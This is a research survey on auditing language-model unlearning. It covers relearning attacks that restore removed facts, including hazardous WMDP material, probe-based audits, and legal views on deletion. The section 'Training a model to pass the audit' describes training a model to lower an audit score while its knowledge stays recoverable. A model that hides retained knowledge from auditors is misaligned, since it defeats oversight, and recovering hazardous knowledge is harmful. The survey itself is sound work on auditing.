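Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed this kind of test for language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They define a fact as removed if changing the fact would not have changed the unlearned weights, apart from randomness in training. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the unlearned weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or in 1949. For an answer $Y$ and an unlearning procedure $U$ applied to weights $\theta$, this means the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ is 0.

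The researchers tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. The model had learned the facts in pretraining, and they included the years of historical events, exam questions and part of WMDP. The researchers trained on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest. To keep the training facts from giving away the test facts, they removed overlapping questions from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections, leaving 785 of 3,260.

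After relearning, the unlearned models' accuracy on the test facts was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. That ratio includes lucky guesses, which would average 25% on these four-option questions. If the original model scored 75%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 66%. Its margin over guessing would be about 82% of the original's, so most of the knowledge would still have come back. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin performance on retained material, relearning restored most of the historical years.

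They also retrained the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU, and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP. Li and colleagues' linear probes had done only slightly better than chance after RMU, so a low probe score doesn't predict low recovery. This is probably because RMU disrupts the activations but leaves most of the weights that store the facts unchanged. A probe uses only the disrupted activations, whereas further training can remove the disruption.

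The results were different for facts that Deeb and Roger added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for made-up people. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so relearning recovered little for those two methods. Relearning did recover the facts in an earlier version of the dataset, which accidentally included some names twice with different birthdays. The corrected result suggests that benchmarks that add facts by fine-tuning, such as TOFU, can make some unlearning methods look more robust than they would be on pretrained facts.

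*Unlearning That Lasts* reports another case in which a model recovered little of what it had unlearned. When retrained on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Some of those nine correct answers may be guesses.

### Whether relearning teaches the answers

Critics can object that relearning may teach the model facts that unlearning had removed. This can happen when the relearning data and the test questions overlap. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models on a small part of MUSE's forget set and then tested them on the forget set. After this relearning, the models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO scored 73.2 and 78.9 for word-for-word copying, higher than the original model's 56.3, so at least some of the copying must have come from the new training.

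When the training and test facts are independent, the objection fails. Let $Y$ be the correct answers to the test questions and $A$ the answers the model gives after relearning. Apart from chance, $A$ depends only on the unlearned weights and the training facts, so

$$I(Y;A) \le I(Y;\theta_U,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;\theta_U\mid T).$$

If the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts, $I(Y;T)$ is zero, and any information in the answers must have been in the weights. This also addresses a subtler version of the objection, that unlearning leaves a gap in the model that makes the lost facts unusually easy to relearn. Such a gap might help a model learn Montenegro's genre quickly from a text about her, but if no training text mentioned her, the gap couldn't supply the genre unless it encoded the answer.

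Real facts are rarely fully independent, and the retain-only control measures how much the training facts help. This is a strong reply to the objection for TOFU but a weaker one for WMDP, which has no retain-only model. In Deeb and Roger's control for the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training. For the pretrained facts, they relied on selecting unrelated questions. Some of the recovered accuracy may have come from regaining a general ability to rule out wrong options, which unlearning had disrupted.

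Facts may remain in a model even if relearning doesn't bring them back. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some facts wouldn't expose the others. The result also depends on the training text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten material brought facts back even when it was about something else. They conclude that structure matters more than topic, so an auditor who picks text on the right topic but in the wrong form may underestimate what remains.

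Deeb and Roger tested whether relearning can recover facts known to be hidden in a model. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then changed only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and relearning restored it to 83%. The model was artificial, but the result shows that relearning can detect stored facts even when a model outputs some birthdays and not others.

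### J-Access and recovery

Song and colleagues tested whether an internal measurement taken before relearning predicts how much knowledge returns, whereas most studies have used relearning to show that a particular method failed. They audited 398 publicly released models, covering eight unlearning methods, on TOFU's forget10. They computed J-Access, their Jacobian lens score (0 for the retain-only model, 1 for the original), only on questions for which the model didn't write any part of the forgotten author's name.

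In their first test, 85% of the 398 models still had more internal access to the names than the retain-only model did, and the difference was statistically significant for 73% after correcting for the number of tests. The median J-Access was 0.69 overall, but medians for individual methods ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. The signal was absent for comparable authors the models had never seen. J-Access also had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the Unlearning Depth Score, so two quite different internal measurements largely agreed.

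For the second test, they trained some of these models again on questions about a subset of the forgotten authors, then tested them on questions about the rest. An answer counted as revived if its word overlap with the correct answer rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. They gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its revival rate. The table shows how J-Access before this training correlated with the adjusted revival rate.

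| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All relearned models, excess revival | 0.35 |
| Same, controlling for forget quality and general performance | 0.33 |
| Within each unlearning method, pooled | 0.45 |
| Within each method, with the lens also looking for words from the answers | 0.71 |
| Number of training steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Only models that passed the output test, excess revival | 0.18 |

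Suppose an auditor picks two of the relearned models at random and predicts that the one with the higher J-Access will recover more. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the auditor will be right about 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.35, 76% at 0.71, and 56% at 0.18. The positive correlation within methods shows that J-Access does more than identify the weaker methods. J-Access also predicted recovery much better when the lens was used to look for the content of the answers as well as names.

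The 0.18 correlation is for models with a forget quality above 0.01, which Song and colleagues count as behaviorally successful. Auditors most need an internal test for these models, because ordinary tests already expose the rest. Song and colleagues claim only that the trend "remains positive" in this group. A correlation of 0.18 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only with about 120 models or more, and they ran relearning on only a subset of the 398 models. The result is therefore weak evidence that J-Access predicts recovery in models that pass the output test. The correlation may be low partly because these models differ less in how much they recover.

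J-Access is also computed with a vocabulary lens, so these correlations don't show how well a linear probe would predict recovery. Relearning results for RMU on WMDP suggest that a linear probe would miss some models that recover.

Two other studies link changes inside a model to recovery. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* describes two kinds of model that can get similar scores on tests based on output tokens. Models whose internal features are mostly intact recover quickly, while those whose features have changed substantially recover with difficulty or not at all. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) seems to find the opposite in 11 models after unlearning on WMDP. Relearning restored more accuracy in models whose internal structure on the forgotten material had changed more during unlearning (rank correlation 0.65, $p=0.030$).

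The studies conflict partly because they define recovery differently. The TRIAGE study measures it as the gain in accuracy over the unlearned model, so models that unlearning had barely changed had almost no accuracy to regain. Some models also recovered little because unlearning had damaged their general abilities. An auditor who checked only accuracy on the forgotten material after relearning might mistake that damage for successful removal.

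### A verdict on a model and a verdict on a fact

Song and colleagues also tried to predict which individual answers would return. They measured success with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. J-Access scored 0.555, or 0.504 when they fixed the direction of the prediction in advance. The answer's probability before relearning scored 0.582, and the best of six membership tests scored 0.579. Adding J-Access to the other measurements improved the prediction by 0.0002.

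None of the measurements predicted well which individual facts would recover, so the poor result isn't specific to the lens. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly blocks a route that the model uses to retrieve many facts. Hong and colleagues' experiments with restored coefficients also indicated this. If so, J-Access might measure how badly the route is blocked, while which facts recover when the route reopens could depend on details of the relearning.

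Noise is another possible explanation. Whether one answer crosses the halfway mark may depend on the order of the training examples, while the average over hundreds of answers is much steadier. An auditor could check this by repeating the relearning with different random seeds. If different facts returned each time, no earlier test could reliably predict which ones would return.

An auditor can therefore use J-Access to decide which of several unlearned models to examine more closely, but not to certify that a particular fact is gone. A ranking of models might help a developer compare ways to remove hazardous biology knowledge. But someone who has asked for a phone number to be deleted needs to know whether that number is gone, and would learn very little about it from a low score for the whole model.

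### Training a model to pass the audit

Because high J-Access is associated with more recovery, a developer might try to prevent recovery by training the model to have low J-Access. Song and colleagues tried this in their third test by adding a penalty on J-Access to an unlearning objective. They trained three models at each of three penalty strengths. The table also includes some models unlearned by other methods. "Deep" means a high Unlearning Depth Score, where 1 is full erasure, and "shallow" means a low one.

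| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Revival after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more of the forgotten answers came back after relearning. The depth score hardly changed, which suggests the information was still in the model. The lens isn't fitted to find the author's name, so J-Access can fall when the model stores the name in a form the lens reads poorly. This change may be easier to produce through training than removing the association.

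The experiment doesn't prove that every penalty of this kind will backfire. Even the strongest penalty left J-Access at 0.55, far above the retain-only level. General performance also fell from 0.53 to 0.47, so the training changed more than J-Access. But the deep GradDiff and RMU models show that low J-Access can accompany very little recovery when the developer hasn't trained against J-Access.

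Reisizadeh and colleagues report better results with a method called PARS. It also penalizes a readout, but the readout is a decoder that they train to recover the forgotten text. If $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the loss for forgetting, $\mathcal{L}_r$ the loss on retained material and $\mathcal{L}_p$ the decoder's prediction loss over a chosen set of layers $L_p$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\mathcal{L}_p\left(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\right)\right], \qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}_p(\theta,\phi).$$

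The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each part. The decoder $\phi^*$ is the best one for the current model, and training then changes the model to make that decoder's predictions worse. If training moves a fact to a new direction in the activations, a refitted decoder can still find it. In principle, this makes information harder to hide than with a lens that isn't fitted to the forgotten text. But the decoders cover only four layers, so information could remain in other layers, or in the model's weights without appearing in the activations.

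The table gives scores before and after relearning. Lower is better, at least down to the level of a retain-only model. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE, word-for-word copying | MUSE, answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

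Of all the methods tested on MUSE, PARS had the lowest scores after relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the reductions relative to SAM as 61% for copying and 19% for questions, but the scores they list give 35% and 10%. On TOFU, PARS tied with NPO after relearning. PARS had started lower, so relearning raised its score by 7.4 points, compared with 1.8 for NPO.

These tests don't include a relearned retain-only model, and the forget set used for testing contained the relearning examples. PARS may therefore have slowed relearning without removing more of the text. Song and colleagues' test is better suited to measuring what remained, because they relearned on some authors, tested on others and subtracted the retain-only result. The two studies' readouts also target different information, so comparing them can't establish whether PARS did better because its decoder adapts to the model.

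There is better-controlled evidence that training on a model's internals can help it resist relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* added a training term that acts on the minor components of a model's representations, and used Deeb and Roger's test to compare models trained with and without it. The models had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material before relearning, but those trained with the term had lower accuracy afterwards on both datasets. Siddiqui and colleagues trained image classifiers to move their weights further from the original network's, without using a readout. These classifiers resisted relearning much better than ones unlearned with methods that act on outputs or representations.

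A researcher could test whether an adaptive readout makes the difference by training two models with the same forgetting objective, one against a fixed lens and the other against a decoder refitted as the model changes. The researcher could then retrain both models, and a retain-only model, on the same few authors to see which had kept more facts about the remaining authors.

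## Whether a probe-only finding should count as recovery

Suppose an unlearned model outputs the forgotten facts no more often than a retain-only model does and assigns them no higher probability. But a linear probe on the unlearned model, tested on people the probe wasn't trained on, predicts the correct answers more accurately than the same kind of probe on the retain-only model. An auditor who has checked the statistical controls and trusts the result still has to decide whether to call it recovery.

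An auditor could count a probe-only finding as recovery, because the developer promised removal, or not count it, because nobody got the model to state the fact. The auditor could also report it as a separate finding that calls for further tests. The best choice depends on what the audit is meant to certify.

### When the developer promised removal

A developer who says that a model no longer holds someone's data is making a claim about the model itself, which can be false even if the data never appears in the model's outputs. A company that promises to shred a letter but locks it in a drawer has broken its promise, even if nobody opens the drawer. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs. By that distinction, a developer who has only suppressed outputs shouldn't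 advertise removal.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* takes the perspective of a company that must respond to a deletion request by making sure nothing identifiable about the deleted data remains. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych also report that their measure of residual information correlates with a model's vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct training data. For them, a positive probe result suggests a security risk as well as a failure to fulfill the deletion request.

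The burden of proof is also an argument for counting a probe-only finding as recovery. The person who asked for deletion can't inspect the model, and output tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. If the evidence is mixed, it seems fair that the party that promised deletion should have to show that the knowledge is gone.

But a developer can break a promise of removal without anyone recovering anything. If it promised that the model would be as it would have been without the data, it also breaks that promise by over-unlearning, because the model's activations then differ from those of a retrained model. That damage doesn't recover Carmen Montenegro's genre. A probe result can therefore be evidence that the developer broke its promise without being evidence that someone can get the fact back.

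### When nobody obtained the fact

Recovering something ordinarily means getting it back. When a probe ranks historical fiction above three other genres, the auditor has supplied all four genres and the model hasn't written any of them.

A probe can also beat its control by a wide margin and still reveal very little. Suppose an auditor trains ten probes, one for each digit of a phone number with ten random digits, and each predicts the right digit 30% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With enough phone numbers to test, the result would be highly statistically significant. But if the probes' errors are independent, all ten digits come out right for only about one number in 170,000. If the other nine digits are also equally likely whenever a probe is wrong, the ten probes together supply about 2.2 of the number's 33 bits of information, roughly as much as learning which fifth of the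 ten billion possibilities contains the number.

This is a good argument against counting weak probe results as recovery, but not against counting strong ones. If each probe were right 99% of the time, someone with the model's weights could read the whole number correctly for about 90% of people. It would be strange to deny that they got it from the model just because they used a probe. Whether a probe result counts as recovery should depend on how much it reveals and to whom.

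### What the person who trains the probe learns

Critics of probes often point out that training one requires the answers. If the probe is then tested on those same answers, its user learns nothing from the model.

The case is different if the probe's training facts are about other people. A code-breaker can work out a cipher from messages whose contents are already known, then use it to read a new message whose contents weren't in the others. In the same way, someone who trains a probe on retained authors and applies it to Montenegro can learn something about her that they didn't know. The retain-only control shows how much of that they could have inferred from the question and general knowledge.

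An attacker also has to know when to believe the probe. They can measure its accuracy on retained people, but those facts weren't unlearned, so the probe will probably do better on them than on the forgotten ones. It might be right 80% of the time on retained people and 41% on forgotten ones. An attacker without the forgotten answers would see only the 80% and trust the probe too much, while an auditor has those answers and can measure the 41%. An audit can therefore establish that information is present even when an attacker would have trouble using it.

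Probes that predict whether a text was in the forget set reveal less about the facts, because the user must already have the text to test it. But membership can itself be sensitive. If the forget set is a clinic's patient records, learning that someone's record was in it reveals that they were a patient there.

### Reporting a separate finding

The third option is to report the results separately, for example "no recovery in 64 samples per question; decodable by a linear probe with access to the weights". The auditor then runs tests that can show whether the information is usable, such as patching it into another model or relearning on other facts.

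Yong and colleagues use a reporting scheme of this kind for image classifiers. They resample ten retrained networks 10,000 times and compare the network being tested with the range from each resample. If it falls outside the range in at least 95% of the resamples, they report a mismatch as detected. If it falls outside in at most 5%, they report no signature. Anything in between is inconclusive. They stress that "no signature" doesn't certify complete forgetting. Song and colleagues likewise want internal audits to be a separate part of an evaluation. Their own score couldn't identify which individual facts would return.

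A probe finding can also prompt a precaution instead of another test. Goel and colleagues turn their probe results into a risk score that determines when a system refuses to answer. This could protect people from misuse by a chatbot's users, but not by someone who has the model's weights.

A developer could use this option to postpone a verdict indefinitely, so the auditor should list the follow-up tests in advance and say what the verdict will be if they are inconclusive.

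### What regulators and courts have decided

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) contains the closest thing to an official test for personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make data-protection law apply consistently across Europe, wrote it after Ireland's data-protection authority asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a deletion request presumably wouldn't apply to an anonymous model.

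The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use, including the extra information that person would need and the time and money it would take to get that information.

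The Board's idea of extraction comes close to linear probing, though its discussion of anonymity doesn't mention linear probes. In a footnote, it counts as extraction deducing personal data from the model itself with little or no use of the query interface. It also accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It warns that some measures make a model's answers safer without reducing the risk from direct access, a distinction much like the one between suppression and removal.

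The labels for a probe trained on public biographies would be extra information that is easy to obtain, but an attacker would also need the weights. The Board says authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, so a probe could matter for the first but not the second. It also tells authorities to consider unintended disclosure, so a developer can't just assume its weights will stay private.

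Goel and colleagues read European law as requiring complete removal. The Board's test is looser, because it requires only an insignificant likelihood rather than zero information. But it puts the burden on the developer, since an authority that can't confirm a claim of anonymity may conclude that the developer has failed to show compliance. The Board gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and its opinion on anonymity doesn't settle exactly what a developer owes someone who requests erasure.

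Copyright law raises a different question, whether a model contains a copy of a work. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court of Justice case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had by then abandoned its claims about training and outputs, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model.

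The judge rejected this argument. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her as saying that an intangible object can count as an article under the relevant law, but that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works isn't an infringing copy. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces a passage in which she described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Getty acknowledged that the weights didn't store the works. She therefore had little reason to decide what evidence would prove storage, let alone whether a probe could.

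A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite result for song lyrics. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), usually called GEMA v OpenAI, the German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over nine songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and it returned recognizable versions. The court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. It held that the models contained them in reproducible form, and that this was a copy under German law.

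OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the outputs. To show that users can do this, it gave the chatbot thirteen small puzzles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. One puzzle was six times six, whose answer supplied the "36" in a line about 36 degrees. The court agreed that users can provoke outputs but found that GEMA's questions were nothing like these puzzles. The same distinction applies to probes. A probe trained on the answers it is tested on resembles the puzzles, because its user has already supplied the content.

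The LG München I didn't require GEMA to locate the lyrics in the weights or explain how the model had memorized them. It also named entropy and perplexity, which measure how certain a model is about a text, as other possible ways to investigate memorization. This suggests the court is somewhat open to evidence based on probabilities.

The court came closest to discussing probes when it said that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. The result didn't depend on this remark, because simple questions had been enough to perceive the copy, and the court cited a legal commentary that disagrees with the remark. A linear probe for an author's genre wouldn't reveal a copy in this sense anyway, since copyright protects the wording of a work and not the facts in it. A trained decoder that wrote out a verse from a model's activations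 would be a closer case, if it hadn't learned the verse from its own training data.

Neither judgment is final. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal in the English case as pending, and the published text of the LG München I judgment gives a case number for an appeal at Munich's higher regional court but no decision date. The Board and the two courts have left open whether a probe-only finding shows that a model still holds personal data or a copy.

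### A definition that an auditor can use

Without a legal rule, the auditor needs a definition of recovery. A workable one is that a specified method, within a specified budget, beats the retain-only control on held-out facts by a set margin at a set confidence level.

Let $\hat A_U$ be the method's measured accuracy on the unlearned model and $\hat A_R$ its accuracy on the retain-only model, both on facts that the method hasn't seen. If $\text{SE}$ is the standard error of the difference and $\delta$ is the margin, the auditor reports recovery at 95% confidence when

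$$\hat A_U-\hat A_R-1.645\,\text{SE} > \delta.$$

The auditor reports no recovery by that method when

$$\hat A_U-\hat A_R+1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta.$$

Otherwise the result is inconclusive. This prevents a small audit from passing a model merely because it found nothing significant.

The budget includes everything the method needs, such as queries, computing time, labeled facts, candidate answers and access to the weights. The margin has to be above zero because an audit with enough questions could detect a difference too small for anyone to use. The margin should be smaller for facts that could do more harm. The auditor must choose the method, budget and margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, the auditor could easily pick the combination that gives the preferred verdict.

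Under this definition, a probe counts if the people of concern in the audit could plausibly use one, so the dispute becomes a practical one about access and resources. Someone who thinks a developer must make its model match the retain-only model completely may still find the definition too lenient. They can ask for a separate verdict on whether the developer kept its promise.

### One invented model

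Suppose a developer makes a model forget the birthplaces of 500 people. An auditor sets a margin of 5 percentage points and asks one question per person, so that the results are roughly independent.

In the generation test, the auditor draws 64 answers to each question. At least one answer names the right town for 31 people (6.2%) with the unlearned model and 29 (5.8%) with the retain-only model. The difference is 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, so its upper bound is about 2.9 points. That is below the margin, so the auditor reports no recovery by a user with 64 attempts.

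The auditor then trains a linear probe for each model on the birthplaces of 2,000 other people. Each probe chooses among four towns in the right country. The unlearned model's probe is right for 205 of the forgotten people (41%), and the retain-only model's probe is right for 140 (28%). The difference is 13 points with a standard error of 3.0, which gives a lower bound of about 8.1. The auditor reports recovery by someone who has the weights, 2,000 labeled birthplaces and a list of four candidate towns.

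These verdicts are compatible because they are about different methods. But the 41% is an average. The probe might do slightly better than the control for everyone, or it might read the birthplaces of about 18% of people perfectly and do no better than the control on the rest. The second possibility is much worse for those people. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for *any* person whose data trained the model, so an average can't show whether the requirement is met. The auditor could check whether the probe is nearly always right when it is most confident, and whether the same people's birthplaces remain readable when the auditor trains new probes on different labeled facts.

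The auditor then trains both models on 100 of the forgotten people and tests them on the other 400. If the unlearned model now writes the right town for 22% and the retain-only model for 7%, the lower bound on the difference is about 11 points, and relearning has recovered the knowledge too. If the figures are 8% and 7%, the upper bound is about 4.1 points, and this amount of relearning hasn't recovered it. The probe result would still be valid in that case, but the auditor would have less reason to expect the model to start writing the answers.

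### How the verdict depends on the purpose

People who use a model through an interface see its text and sometimes its token probabilities. According to the Munich judgment, for example, users of OpenAI's programming interface could request token probabilities. Training a probe requires the model's activations, which these users don't have, so a probe-only finding is weak evidence of what they can obtain. Such a finding matters more if an employee might misuse the model or someone might steal its weights.

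Once a model's weights are released, anyone can train a probe on the model or fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall the weights. If the labels and candidate answers are easy to get, a probe belongs in the list of methods. A probe that picks the right genre from a short list would then count as recovery, but the phone-number probes, with 30% accuracy, would not meet any sensible margin for recovering complete numbers.

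An erasure request concerns one person, whose data may still be readable even when the average result for the forget set suggests the data was removed. The developer also made that person a promise about the model itself. A probe finding is therefore a reason to withhold a certificate of removal until the follow-up tests are complete, even if only the developer has the weights.

With hazardous knowledge, the concern is whether someone could get useful instructions from the model. A probe that picks the right option out of four might help someone who is already choosing between a few methods, but it can't write the missing steps. A probe that finds nothing doesn't give much assurance that the model is safe either, as Deeb and Roger showed with their relearning of the RMU model. Relearning and free-text tests should therefore count for more than probes.

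The verdicts in this table are a proposal based on the definition and arguments above, and no court, regulator or standards body has adopted them. They assume that each result exceeds the retain-only control by the chosen margin.

| Finding | Model behind an interface | Released weights | Personal-data erasure | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the facts within a realistic budget | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery |
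| Only the answer probabilities reveal the facts | Recovery if users can see probabilities; otherwise a separate finding | Recovery | Recovery if someone likely to seek the data can see them; otherwise no certificate yet | Separate finding; test free text |
| Relearning on other facts brings the answers back | Recovery if users can fine-tune; otherwise a separate finding | Recovery | Removal not shown, so no certificate | Recovery if others can fine-tune the model; otherwise a separate finding |
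| Only a probe tested on held-out facts finds them | Separate finding | Recovery if labels and candidate answers are easy to get | Separate finding; no certificate until follow-up tests | Separate finding; test relearning before release |
| A probe detects only forget-set membership | No fact recovered | Separate finding | Separate finding, since membership may be private | No fact recovered |

### False alarms and false assurance

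If an auditor counts a harmless trace as recovery, the developer may retrain the model or repeat the unlearning for no benefit, and extra unlearning can damage the model's other abilities. Failing every model with a detectable trace could also encourage developers to train against the test. This backfired when Song and colleagues tried it with their own score.

False assurance may lead someone to stop pursuing a deletion request because the data was certified as deleted, or lead a developer to release weights that others can easily retrain to give dangerous advice. The people harmed usually have no way to check the audit.

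Suppose $p$ is the probability that the knowledge is usable, $C_A$ is the cost of a false alarm, and $C_F$ is the cost of false assurance. Withholding the certificate has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A+C_F}.$$

For example, an auditor might think that 20% of models passing the output tests contain usable knowledge, and that a probe test is positive for 80% of those models and for 40% of the rest. A positive result then raises the probability that a model contains usable knowledge from 20% to 33%. If false assurance and wrongly withholding a certificate are equally bad, the threshold for withholding is 50%, and the auditor should still issue the certificate. If false assurance is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and the auditor should withhold it. These rates are invented. To estimate real ones, auditors would have to run probe tests on many models and then find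 out which models recover.

A follow-up test is usually worth running when the probability is near the threshold, because losing a day to relearning experiments is much less serious than making either mistake. If users can reach the model only through an interface, the developer can leave some of that testing until after deployment, since it can still withdraw the model if the results are bad. If the developer is releasing the weights, that testing has to happen before the release.
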